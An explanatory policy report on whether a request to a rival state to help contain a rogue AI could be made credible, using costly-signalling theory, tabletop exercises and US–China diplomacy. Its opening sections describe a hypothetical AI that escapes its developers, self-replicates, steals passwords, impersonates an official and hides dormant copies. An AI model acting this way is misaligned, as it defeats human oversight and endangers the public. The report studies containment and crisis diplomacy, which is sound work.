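# Costly signals and confidence-building measures that could make an emergency request credible

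## Why a rival would doubt a request to contain a rogue AI

An emergency request is one state's urgent appeal to a rival to help contain a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and of any government. Two older bodies of work bear on whether the rival would believe the request. The theory of costly signals concerns statements or acts that put the sender at a disadvantage, and that inform the rival only if a deceiver would be less willing to accept that disadvantage. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are the agreed routines of notification, contact points and inspection by which hostile states try to avoid misreading each other.

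Suppose that late one evening the US government finds copies of an AI system running on rented servers in a dozen countries, including China. The copies steal passwords and keep replicating, and the company that trained the system cannot recall them. An official in Washington calls Beijing and asks it to cut certain international links, block several thousand internet addresses, and shut down four named data centres before morning. The officials in Beijing cannot see what Washington sees, but they notice that an attacker would want much the same things switched off in the first hours of a war.

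Washington has to ask for help because it cannot contain a rogue AI alone. There is no single place to shut down a strong AI that runs across many machines, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that once such a system has entrenched itself globally, a state must either coordinate with other states or violate their sovereignty.

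### What the requester may ask for

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. He sorts the responses into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility. In Class 1, authorities shut down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, disrupt networks and recall robots. In Class 2, they cut power and production across wide areas. He thinks the collateral damage from Class 2 would probably reach billions of people through its effects on medicine, food and water.

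The network measures have been studied in the most technical detail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, examines them. Networks find each other by announcing which blocks of addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone providers withdrew those announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but many of the providers are outside the United States, and the US government could not simply order them to do it. Twelve organisations run the thirteen root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so neither China nor Russia could help much there. Vermeer estimates that disabling the ten or twenty largest exchange points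 (the buildings where networks hand traffic to each other) along with key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

The table lists the main steps. Gruetzemacher does not discuss geopolitics, so the right-hand column is inferred from what each step switches off, except in the last row, where Vermeer makes the point himself.

| What the requester may ask for | Intended effect on the AI | What the rival would expose itself to |
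|---|---|---|
| Find the machines on which the AI runs | Operators can switch off those machines and spare the rest | Search results that show where its computing power sits and how well it can see into its own networks |
| Block a list of addresses | Copies lose touch with each other | A list that the requester wrote, and that may include services its own agencies or firms rely on |
| Isolate or shut down data centres | The AI loses hardware | Loss of everything else in those buildings, perhaps including government and military work |
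| Withdraw routes, close exchange points, cut cables | The AI spreads more slowly between countries | Loss of contact with allies and embassies, and of the outside news against which it could check the request |
| Disable robots, drones and autonomous vehicles | The AI loses its reach into the physical world | Fewer machines for its own forces and industry |
| Cut power and stop factories | The AI loses energy and replacement parts | Civilian deaths, and a country that cannot mobilise |
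| Tolerate an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations in space | Electronics fail over a wide area | An event that looks "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" |

In the last row, the requester asks only that the rival hold its fire. Vermeer doubts that the electromagnetic pulse would work, because ordinary buildings shield electronics and covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations.

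The options are worse for the rival than they look because of their breadth and duration. Ideally the requester would name a few infected machines, but tracking down a rogue AI "could be very difficult or effectively impossible", according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). A requester who cannot find the infected machines will ask for measures covering the whole building or region. Those measures may also last a long time. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, where an automatic cut-out can trip and reset quickly, from an AI that works against its containment. In the second case, authorities must keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the AI may have left dormant copies that restart when the network comes back. A government that agrees to shut down data centres therefore cannot tell its people when they will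 reopen.

### Authentic, sincere, accurate

The officials in Beijing could doubt whether a request is authentic, sincere or accurate. It is authentic if it really comes from the government whose name it bears, sincere if that government believes what it says and has no hidden aim, and accurate if the danger is real. A request can fail any one of these tests and still pass the other two.

Suppose the outbreak is real and Washington is honestly alarmed, but the message that reaches Beijing comes from the AI itself, which has imitated an American official's voice and replaced the address list with the addresses of China's own security teams. The only failure is that the message is not authentic. Or suppose the call is genuine and the AI is loose, but someone in Washington has added the links that serve a Chinese radar network to the list, because the chance may not come again. That request is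 authentic and accurate but insincere. In a third case, the call is genuine and everyone in Washington means well, but the request is inaccurate because analysts have mistaken a criminal gang's automated hacking tools for an AI that nobody controls.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. If experts within one country cannot agree on when to sound the alarm, a rival has little reason to accept another government's alarm as fact.

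Each doubt has a different remedy. Prearranged channels, with a dedicated line, codes, and officials who know each other's voices, address the doubt about authenticity. Washington and Beijing have begun work on this. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a direct channel for warnings of serious AI incidents was still being set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Costly signals address the doubt about sincerity. Hard evidence, which the rival can check for itself whatever it thinks of the sender, addresses the doubt about accuracy.

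The remedies are poor substitutes for each other. A perfect hotline proves who is speaking but not that they are telling the truth. A costly signal does not show that a claim is accurate, since a government that is honestly mistaken would send one as readily as a government that is right. Hard evidence helps a little with doubts other than the one it addresses. If Chinese engineers confirm from a sample that the AI exists and spreads, they have ruled out the possibility that Washington invented it, but not the possibility that Washington padded the list.

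The rival can safely do everything on the list only if all three conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If officials in Beijing put 0.9 on the call being authentic, 0.5 on its being sincere if it is authentic, and 0.8 on its being accurate if it is both, the product is 0.36. A channel that guaranteed authenticity would raise the product to 0.40, while raising the probability of sincerity from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to about 0.65. These figures are invented, and authenticity might well be the weakest of the three in a crisis where the AI has got into the telephone network. But between two governments that already have working lines to each other, most of the doubt is probably about sincerity.

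### What American players did when they did not know who had attacked them

The closest thing to an experiment is a RAND tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of it, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

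In the first of the scenario's two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused much other disruption across the country. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through systems worldwide, and begun to seize factories, though nobody knew what the agents wanted.

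By the RAND team's count, the four sessions had 50 seats. Current or former government principals filled seven, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. Nine of the twelve players in the third session were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth came from government.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because it would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep collaboration. In every session some players called for better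 ways to trace such attacks, and they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The three doubts also came up here, from the victim's side. Players in one session pointed out that a rogue AI of this kind would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so nobody could rely on ordinary channels. Players asked for ways to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They feared that China or another state would exploit the emergency, and wanted options to deter that. Yet in all four sessions they said that Chinese cooperation would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up in advance, would help.

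This is limited evidence about emergency requests because the players were Americans judging an attack on their own country. Nobody played a rival who had received a request and had a few hours to answer it. Later exercises have the same gap. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France also played members of a cabinet, facing criminals who were misusing an AI model.

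Still, it seems fair to apply the result to China as well. The attacks in the RAND scenario are worldwide, so Chinese systems would presumably be failing too, and China's leaders would be asking whether the United States was responsible. If so, they would face the same choice as the American players. The exercise itself would give them another reason for suspicion, because they can read in RAND's published report that American players, hit by an attack they could not trace, talked about moving first in the Taiwan Strait. An American plea for help would arrive when Chinese planners had most cause to fear an American mobilisation.

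### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Talks held in calmer conditions also give a little evidence of how Chinese officials have received the subject. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts did so in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation included officials from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce, and the Chinese delegation included officials from several ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

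Both governments described the talks politely in public. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", but said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, reported in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), was equally warm, but recorded a firm stance against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

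Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a less flattering account, published in May 2026. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as another American effort to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap".

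Officials who think runaway AI is an academic question will doubt that an emergency request is accurate, and those who think American proposals for restraint are traps will doubt that it is sincere, since it proposes restraint in its most extreme form. The history of arms control may not reassure them either. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a Beijing meeting in which an American mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination and a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

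The Geneva talks are limited evidence, though. The participants were mid-level officials, and neither government was aiming at substantive results, as RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) notes. The unflattering account of the talks rests on two-year-old recollections. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part, doubts that the Chinese were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. Six months after Geneva, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so the fear of a trap does not rule out every agreement. Opinion has also shifted since then. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, had prompted quiet discussions in spring 2026 about reviving an emergency channel.

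The United States would also be suspicious if Beijing made the request. Semafor reported after the May 2026 Beijing summit that even Americans who favour an AI channel with China are wary of trusting it, and some in Washington suspect that China is only pretending to lack interest in human-level AI.

### How far the shared danger answers the suspicion

The best reason for suspicion is that compliance weakens the rival's defences whether or not the request is honest. Nearly every proposed step takes away something the rival would need in a war: communications, computing power, electricity, or the ability to see what is happening abroad. A deceiver could achieve all this with a telephone call. The deadline imposed by a real outbreak would also suit a deceiver, because it leaves no time to check. The rival has to weigh this risk against an effect on the AI that even Vermeer, who takes the threat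 seriously, considers uncertain.

A rival also has reason to take the request seriously, because a rogue AI threatens both states. If copies are already running on Chinese servers, refusing to help would leave Chinese water and power systems open to the same agents and give the agents more time. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026, *Ahead of Beijing*) made this case in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, arguing that AI carries "risks neither country can manage alone" and that working together on them is not a concession. They came home believing that there was a basis for structured dialogue, though they had gone there to advocate it.

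The argument from shared danger is a good one, but it assumes that the warning is accurate, so it won't persuade an official who thinks runaway AI is only a theoretical risk. It also doesn't rule out a padded list, since a government can face a real common enemy and still try to come out of the emergency ahead. How much the argument counts probably depends on what the rival can see at home. If Chinese engineers are already watching strange processes copy themselves between their own machines, they can see the danger, and the American call mostly helps them identify it. If the outbreak has not reached China yet, which is when blocking it would do the most good, Chinese officials have only Washington's word for the danger. A deceiver could give the same warning just as urgently and easily, which is why economists call such a statement cheap talk.

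## When a costly signal separates a sincere request from a trick

If Washington did something that only an honest government was willing to do, officials in Beijing would learn more than they could from a telephone call. The classic account of when such acts exist is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about hiring.

### From job applicants to governments

In Spence's example, an employer cannot see how good applicants are before hiring them. Some produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2, but all of them would claim to be worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage of 1, so he doesn't study. A stronger applicant who studies ends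 up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. The employer can now tell them apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate them, because below 1 everyone studies and above 2 nobody does.

This depends on education costing stronger applicants less. Spence points out that if it cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

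Spence's employer also learns from practice, because he hires repeatedly, sees how people turn out, and corrects his beliefs. A government may receive only one emergency request in its history, so it would lack that practice. Since many different requirements would work, two governments that had never discussed the matter could easily settle on different ones. Washington might think it had done enough while Beijing was still waiting for something bigger.

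The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Spence thanked for steering him toward interesting problems, had proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Spence also borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis. According to a profile, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis contrasted signals, which an actor can send easily, with indices, which are either too hard to fake or inherent to the actor. Spence used "index" for anything an applicant cannot change, such as age. In an emergency, the closest thing to an index would be damage that Chinese engineers could observe from outside, such as American banks and airports dropping off the network. Washington could stage such outages, but few governments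 would want to.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send to other states. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because voters will punish them. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Most later work was about threats, where a leader tries to prove a willingness to fight. A government making an emergency request instead has to offer what political scientists call reassurance, which is proof that it will not take advantage of a rival who lowers its guard.

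### How sure the rival has to be

Suppose that Beijing has satisfied itself that the call really comes from Washington. If Washington is sincere, China does better by complying than by refusing, and G is the size of that gain. If Washington is a deceiver, China does worse by complying, and L is the size of that loss. When Beijing puts the probability of sincerity at p, complying is worth pG − (1 − p)L more than refusing. That is zero or better when

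p ≥ L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of sincerity at which granting the request is worthwhile.

A sincere government can still be mistaken about the danger, so G must be averaged over the cases where it is right and wrong. Suppose Chinese help is worth 30 if the outbreak is real, and the pointless disruption harms China by 20 if it is not. With a 0.8 chance that a sincere warning is accurate, G = 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20. Let L be 80, since being tricked into switching off one's defences is much worse than a night of economic disruption. The threshold is then 80/(20 + 80) = 0.8.

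If Beijing starts out thinking there is a 0.3 chance that Washington is sincere, a signal must be about 9.3 times as likely to come from a sincere requester as from a deceiver to raise that chance to 0.8. This factor is the signal's likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds of sincerity. A probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 4/0.43.

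Cheap talk has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change Beijing's estimate of whether the request is sincere. An act that 95 percent of sincere governments and 10 percent of deceivers would perform has a ratio of 9.5, which raises the probability that the request is sincere from 0.3 to just over 0.8. Even if every sincere government would perform the act, Beijing could comply only if no more than about one deceiver in nine would do the same.

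The likelihood ratio needed also depends heavily on the prior. At a prior of 0.6, perhaps after some years of decent relations, a ratio of about 2.7 would be enough. At 0.1, Washington would need 36. The threshold rises towards certainty as the possible loss grows. Some officials will reason from the worst case, in which the request is the opening of a war that ends their government. If they set L at 2,000 instead of 80, the threshold is 0.99 and the likelihood ratio has to exceed 200. A government is unlikely to be able to send a signal that strong in one night, so those officials would refuse whatever Washington did, unless it asked for something less dangerous.

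### What each kind of requester would pay

Suppose that Chinese compliance is worth 100 to a sincere American government, because the rogue AI is in its power grid, and 60 to a deceptive one that has invented the outbreak to get unhindered access to Chinese networks for a night. (These units measure what Washington would give up, and are unrelated to those of G and L.) Suppose also that Washington can take a visible step that means giving up 70, such as closing its own largest commercial cloud regions. If China then complies, the sincere government comes out 30 ahead, while the deceptive one comes out 10 behind and so has no reason to take the step.

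A signal separates a sincere requester from a deceiver if it costs the sincere requester less than they gain from compliance and costs the deceiver more than they gain. If compliance is worth 100 to the sincere requester and 60 to the deceiver, and the signal costs both the same, any cost between 60 and 100 separates them. Separation can also come from differences in cost, as in Spence's labour market model, where the reward is the same for everybody.

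The condition is easy to break, as the table shows.

| Case | Sincere requester | Deceiver | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 70 for both | 100 − 70 = 30 | 60 − 70 = −10 | Only the sincere requester |
| The act costs the deceiver only 30 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 | Both |
| The deceiver's prize is 500 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 500 − 70 = 430 | Both |
| The prize is 500 and the cost is 510 for both | 100 − 510 = −410 | 500 − 510 = −10 | Neither |

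An act can easily cost a deceiver less than it costs a sincere government. A government that has planned its trick for months can choose a holiday weekend, warn its favoured firms, and move military traffic onto private lines, so closing the public cloud hurts it much less than it would hurt a government surprised by the outbreak. A bigger gesture doesn't help if the ratio of the two costs stays the same. Raising the deceiver's cost from 30 to above 60 would take an act that costs a sincere government more than 140, and Washington would accept at most 100.

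A large gain from deception causes the same problem. If compliance would let a deceiver win a war over Taiwan, the deceiver might value it at 500, and no sincere government would accept a loss large enough to deter the deceiver. Washington could then distinguish itself from a deceiver only by reducing what the deceiver would gain, or by taking an action that would hurt a deceiver at least five times as much as an honest government.

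The figures above assume that China complies once it sees the signal. If a sincere U.S. government thinks there is only a 60 percent chance of that, its expected gain falls from 100 to 60, and it won't spend 70 on the signal either. It needs to be at least 70 percent confident that China will comply. The two governments could therefore get stuck, with Beijing waiting for the signal and Washington unwilling to send one that Beijing may ignore.

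A country that the AI has already crippled may have nothing left to close as a costly signal. Once Beijing expects sincere requesters to send such a signal, it will read the country's failure to send one as a sign of deceit.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two devices differ both in when leaders bear the cost and in whether it depends on what they do later. Leaders who sink costs bear them now, whatever they do later, while leaders who tie their hands bear costs later, and only if they break their word. Quek calls the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs. He was writing about threats, so the examples in the table are adapted to an emergency request.

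| Kind of cost | When the requester pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | The president promises on television that the list of systems to shut down contains nothing military and that US forces will not move | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens next | The requester closes its own cloud regions for a night before it calls | A deceiver with a big enough prize will pay too |
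| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens next | The requester shuts down data centres in a way that takes two weeks to undo, and loses business every day | If the shutdown is easy to reverse, the requester can stop paying |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A neutral bank holds a large deposit and returns it when an inquiry finds no attack | Someone has to set up the bank and the inquiry in advance |

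Tied-hands promises look like the best signal for an honest requester, but they are hard to use in an emergency. A credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but needn't be for an honest one, as Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. An honest requester loses nothing by making the promise, even if the rival refuses, so it doesn't need to be confident that the rival will comply. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation goes on, and a request due tomorrow morning leaves no time for that. The promise also has to be public to work, and a televised speech would alert everyone else, perhaps including the AI.

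Private diplomacy may still have a little value, though. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that seemingly costless statements can carry information when they risk a breach in the wider relationship. A deliberate false alarm about a rogue AI would surely cause such a breach if China discovered it. That risk should deter a government that wants to steal some data and go on trading afterwards, but hardly one that is about to start a war and has already given up on the relationship.

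Costly signals are rarely pure sunk costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models mobilisation as costing money whether or not war follows and also making the mobilising state more likely to win. With both effects in the model, a state can sometimes gain by bluffing, which it cannot in models with only one of them. Similarly, cutting a country off from the internet costs American firms money but also makes the United States harder for Chinese hackers to reach in a war. Beijing would have to subtract that military benefit to judge how much Washington had given up.

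Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining it for decades is an installment cost. He adds that some installments are irrevocable and others are only promises. Washington could revoke a promise to keep American data centres shut down for as long as Chinese ones are, so it would need to tie its hands in some other way to make the promise believable.

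Quek compares reducible costs to packing your bags before you threaten to move out, since you have then done part of the work of leaving. His examples from international politics include bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime but save lives in a war, so only a government that might really fight can recover the expense. He thinks such preparations help explain why fairly inexpensive gestures sometimes worked in the Cold War. On the day President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of US personnel from the base at Guantanamo. A Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties reached Khrushchev shortly before he proposed a settlement.

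A government that sincerely planned to cut its own networks would also ready its hospitals, stockpile generator fuel and perhaps move officials' families. To Beijing, these honest precautions would look like preparations for war. The requester needs to take costly steps that would benefit it if it showed restraint, but ordinary emergency preparations would benefit it if it fought.

One candidate is an escrow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it as a way for the United States to convince rivals that it would not use a commanding lead in AI to threaten their survival. A third party would hold American money, or perhaps American AI chips, and the United States would lose them if it broke its commitment. They see three difficulties. It is unclear when the United States should get the deposit back, it is hard to set an amount that is both affordable and large enough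 to deter, and an aggressive United States might simply seize the assets. A short emergency makes the timing much easier, because the parties can agree to return the deposit once the systems are running and inspectors have looked for signs of an attack, but it doesn't make the amount easier to set. The parties would also have to agree on the terms in advance, because they would have no time to negotiate during the emergency.

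The same objection applies to the best-known attempt to bring the four kinds of cost into AI policy. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a cost "if they back down" or fail to make good on a promise or threat. Strictly, this definition fits only costs that depend on later behaviour, though the brief goes on to list all four kinds. Its examples are mostly slow: public commitments to test AI models, investment in testing facilities, tools that account for how data centres use AI chips, and AI systems whose workings are easier to understand. A government could not begin any of these on the night of an outbreak, but some could make a later signal easier to interpret. If Chinese officials already had a trusted way to see what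 American chips were doing, they could confirm that a data centre had really shut down.

CSET also warns that a government may misread signals, and that several sent at once can contradict each other. It suggests trying out costly signals in exercises and focused dialogues with competitors as well as allies. That seems a sensible way to align the two governments' expectations, since they would not have the repeated rounds of hiring in Spence's model.

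Washington could also commit in advance to a specific costly signal. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) recommends that states trying to deter an attack commit, through laws or automated algorithms, to sending particular costly signals under particular conditions, while remaining free to decide whether to fight. An equivalent law might close certain American cloud regions whenever the president sent an emergency request. No president could then send a request without causing that disruption, and Beijing would know what to look for. But a government planning a trick would also know which regions would close, and could spend months reducing the harm to itself.

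### Why it is harder to reassure than to threaten

Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, though not impossible. One reason is that reassurance usually leaves even an honest sender worse off. A government that really intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, and the weapons it buys to show its resolve will be useful in the war. A government that wants to prove it is harmless generally has to make itself more vulnerable, for instance by giving up weapons it might need against someone else. If the United States shut down its networks to convince China, it would also expose itself to Russia.

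This matters for the rival's calculation because the likelihood ratio depends on how many sincere governments would send the signal, as well as how many deceivers would. In the earlier example, 95 percent of sincere governments and 10 percent of deceivers would send it, and China had just enough reason to comply. Suppose the signal requires such a large sacrifice that only 60 percent of sincere governments would send it, while the share of deceivers stays at 10 percent. The ratio then drops to 6, and Beijing's probability that the request is sincere reaches only 0.72, which is too low for it to comply.

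Yoder also doubts that leaders can easily bind themselves to promises they make to a rival. Voters tend to value toughness, so they may not mind if their president breaks his word to Beijing, especially if the country gains from it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, though Patell and Guest cite one that found audience costs could support assurances. An emergency request might be a partial exception, because many other countries would be fighting the same AI, or believe they were, and a government caught faking such a warning would have made the next real one much harder to believe. Those countries' anger might matter more than that of American voters.

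The most troubling case is a government that is telling the truth about the outbreak but has padded its list with, say, Chinese radar links. It gains everything a sincere government gains plus the value of the trick, for a total of 160 if we simply add 60 and 100. It would therefore accept any loss that a sincere government would accept to make its request credible.

Patell and Guest prove essentially the same result for a state on its way to dominance through AI. In their model, a restrained state wants only to avoid a preventive war, so it will give up no more than it would lose in that war. An aggressive state also wants to dominate its rival, so it will always give up more. Sunk and installment costs therefore can't separate the two. The result is weaker for emergency requests. A hoaxer has no outbreak to contain, so it may well gain less than a sincere requester would, and a sunk cost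 can then expose it, though not the government with the padded list.

Costs that depend on later behaviour can still help, by changing what the requesting government does. Suppose Washington has deposited something worth 70 to it, and forfeits the deposit only if inspectors find that it abused the shutdown. It gets 100 by behaving well and 160 − 70 = 90 by cheating, so it behaves well. Beijing still doesn't know whether Washington had bad intentions, but it no longer needs to. Patell and Guest derive the condition that the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. In practice the deposit would need to be larger, because inspectors will sometimes miss abuse. A deposit of 70 deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is above about 86 percent, while a deposit of 140 deters it at 43 percent.

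Getting caught is far from certain, partly because a state can often explain a hostile act by pointing to a harmless motive, which is another barrier Yoder describes. If China later complains about the radar links, Washington can reply that the AI was using them, and in a real outbreak this might be true.

### Whether a request that lasts only days is easier to trust

Patell and Guest describe two problems that weaken any costly signal about advanced AI. The first, power shift, is that a signal sent today must still constrain the United States after AI has made it far more powerful. By then, a forfeited deposit might look trivial and other countries might be unable to punish it. The second, type shift, is that a state's intentions can change, although theories of signalling usually assume they stay fixed. Leaders change, and the same leaders may want more once they can get more.

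Both problems grow with time, so a request that lasts a few days should suffer less from them. That seems largely right for power shift. The US economy will be about the same size next week, so a deposit will hurt about as much then as it does now, and US allies will still be there to object.

Complying with the request, however, would itself shift power within hours. Each link China cuts and each data centre it closes weakens it relative to a United States that has kept its own running. In Patell and Guest's scenario, the rival has some years to prepare before the balance tips, whereas here China would tip the balance itself by granting the request. But China could usually reverse these steps. If it became suspicious, it could switch a data centre back on, provided nobody had attacked in the meantime, though cut cables and damaged power stations would take much longer to restore.

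The rival's rule also covers type shift, a later change in Washington's intentions. Suppose a signal has made Beijing certain that Washington is sincere tonight, and let q be the chance that Washington turns against China before the systems are back. Beijing should comply only if q is no more than G/(G + L), which is 0.2 with the earlier figures. Patell and Guest find an equivalent condition for preventive war, in which a rival refrains from attacking only while the chance of a change in intentions is at most the cost of war divided by the loss from being dominated.

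If that chance were a steady 1 percent a day, Beijing could comply for about 22 days before the total reached 0.2. If the signal had left it only 90 percent sure at the start, it could comply for fewer than 12. A three-day request is well within both limits.

Intentions probably don't drift at a steady rate in a crisis, though. The temptation to take advantage is strongest at the start, when the rival's defences go down. The facts may change too, and the players in RAND's exercise showed how much depends on who gets the blame. A government could sincerely ask for help on Monday, receive intelligence on Tuesday that a Chinese laboratory had released the AI, and by Wednesday be considering how to exploit the Chinese radar stations that had been switched off. If Beijing is 90 percent sure of Washington's sincerity at the outset and puts the chance of such a reversal at 15 percent, its confidence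 that Washington will remain sincere is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which is below the threshold even for a request that lasts one night.

Washington also cannot honestly promise that the shutdown will last only one night, since according to Gruetzemacher the end date depends on verifying that the AI is gone. If it lasts weeks, both problems return. Chinese AI companies would lose weeks of work while American ones might not, and more people in Washington would have had time to change their minds. Patell and Guest suggest continuous diplomacy as a partial remedy for type shift, since each contact gives the rival new evidence about current intentions. During a shutdown, the two governments would therefore have to talk every day, over lines they had deliberately left off the list.

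## How rivals have reacted to costly signals and warnings

These calculations assume that officials in Beijing would read a signal roughly as a careful statistician would. Researchers have tested that assumption on volunteers, most of them American. In a few historical cases, leaders have had to interpret a rival's sacrifice or warning.

### Experiments with costly threats

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. He randomly gave some players more reason to fight than others, and let them pay to back up a threat. Players with more reason to fight paid more often, as Fearon's theory predicts, and expected their opponents to give way. But their opponents were as likely to give way to a free threat as to one the sender had paid for. Quek calls this a sender-receiver gap. A requester could make the same mistake as these senders if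 it closed its own data centres and assumed that Beijing understood how much this hurt.

Quek had already reported the same split in his doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), where he rated the historical evidence for costly signalling inconclusive. He also studied three ways of enforcing a bargain after the parties have struck it, and all three reduced conflict in both his experiments and his historical cases. That is a point in favour of a deposit that the requester forfeits if it cheats.

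Receivers may have ignored the signal because its cost was too low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek later tested larger costs in four experiments, one for each of his four kinds of cost, with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each respondent read about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute. Country X threatened war unless Country Z withdrew, and the threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

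For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, respondents found a threat that cost 2 no more believable than a free one, but a threat that cost 10 much more believable. Only reducible costs, which X recovers if it keeps its word, made the threat more credible even at 2. The null result from 2016 therefore held at the low cost level but not at the high one. If this carries over to emergency requests, a token gesture such as closing one minor cloud region would achieve little, while a refundable deposit might work even if it were fairly small. However, the respondents judged only threats, not reassurances.

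### Experiments with reassurance

Most signalling experiments have this limitation, according to Seok Joon Kim's *Quick on the Draw*. Kim compared hostile with friendly acts in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as good evidence of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part of it as evidence of goodwill.

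Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, went further and had people play for real payoffs. They were testing a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd of the security dilemma, in which two states that mean no harm end up competing because each fears the other. Each player is either benign or hostile and does not know which the other is. In each of two rounds, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate the model, the payoffs are:

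| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| I defect while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| I cooperate while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

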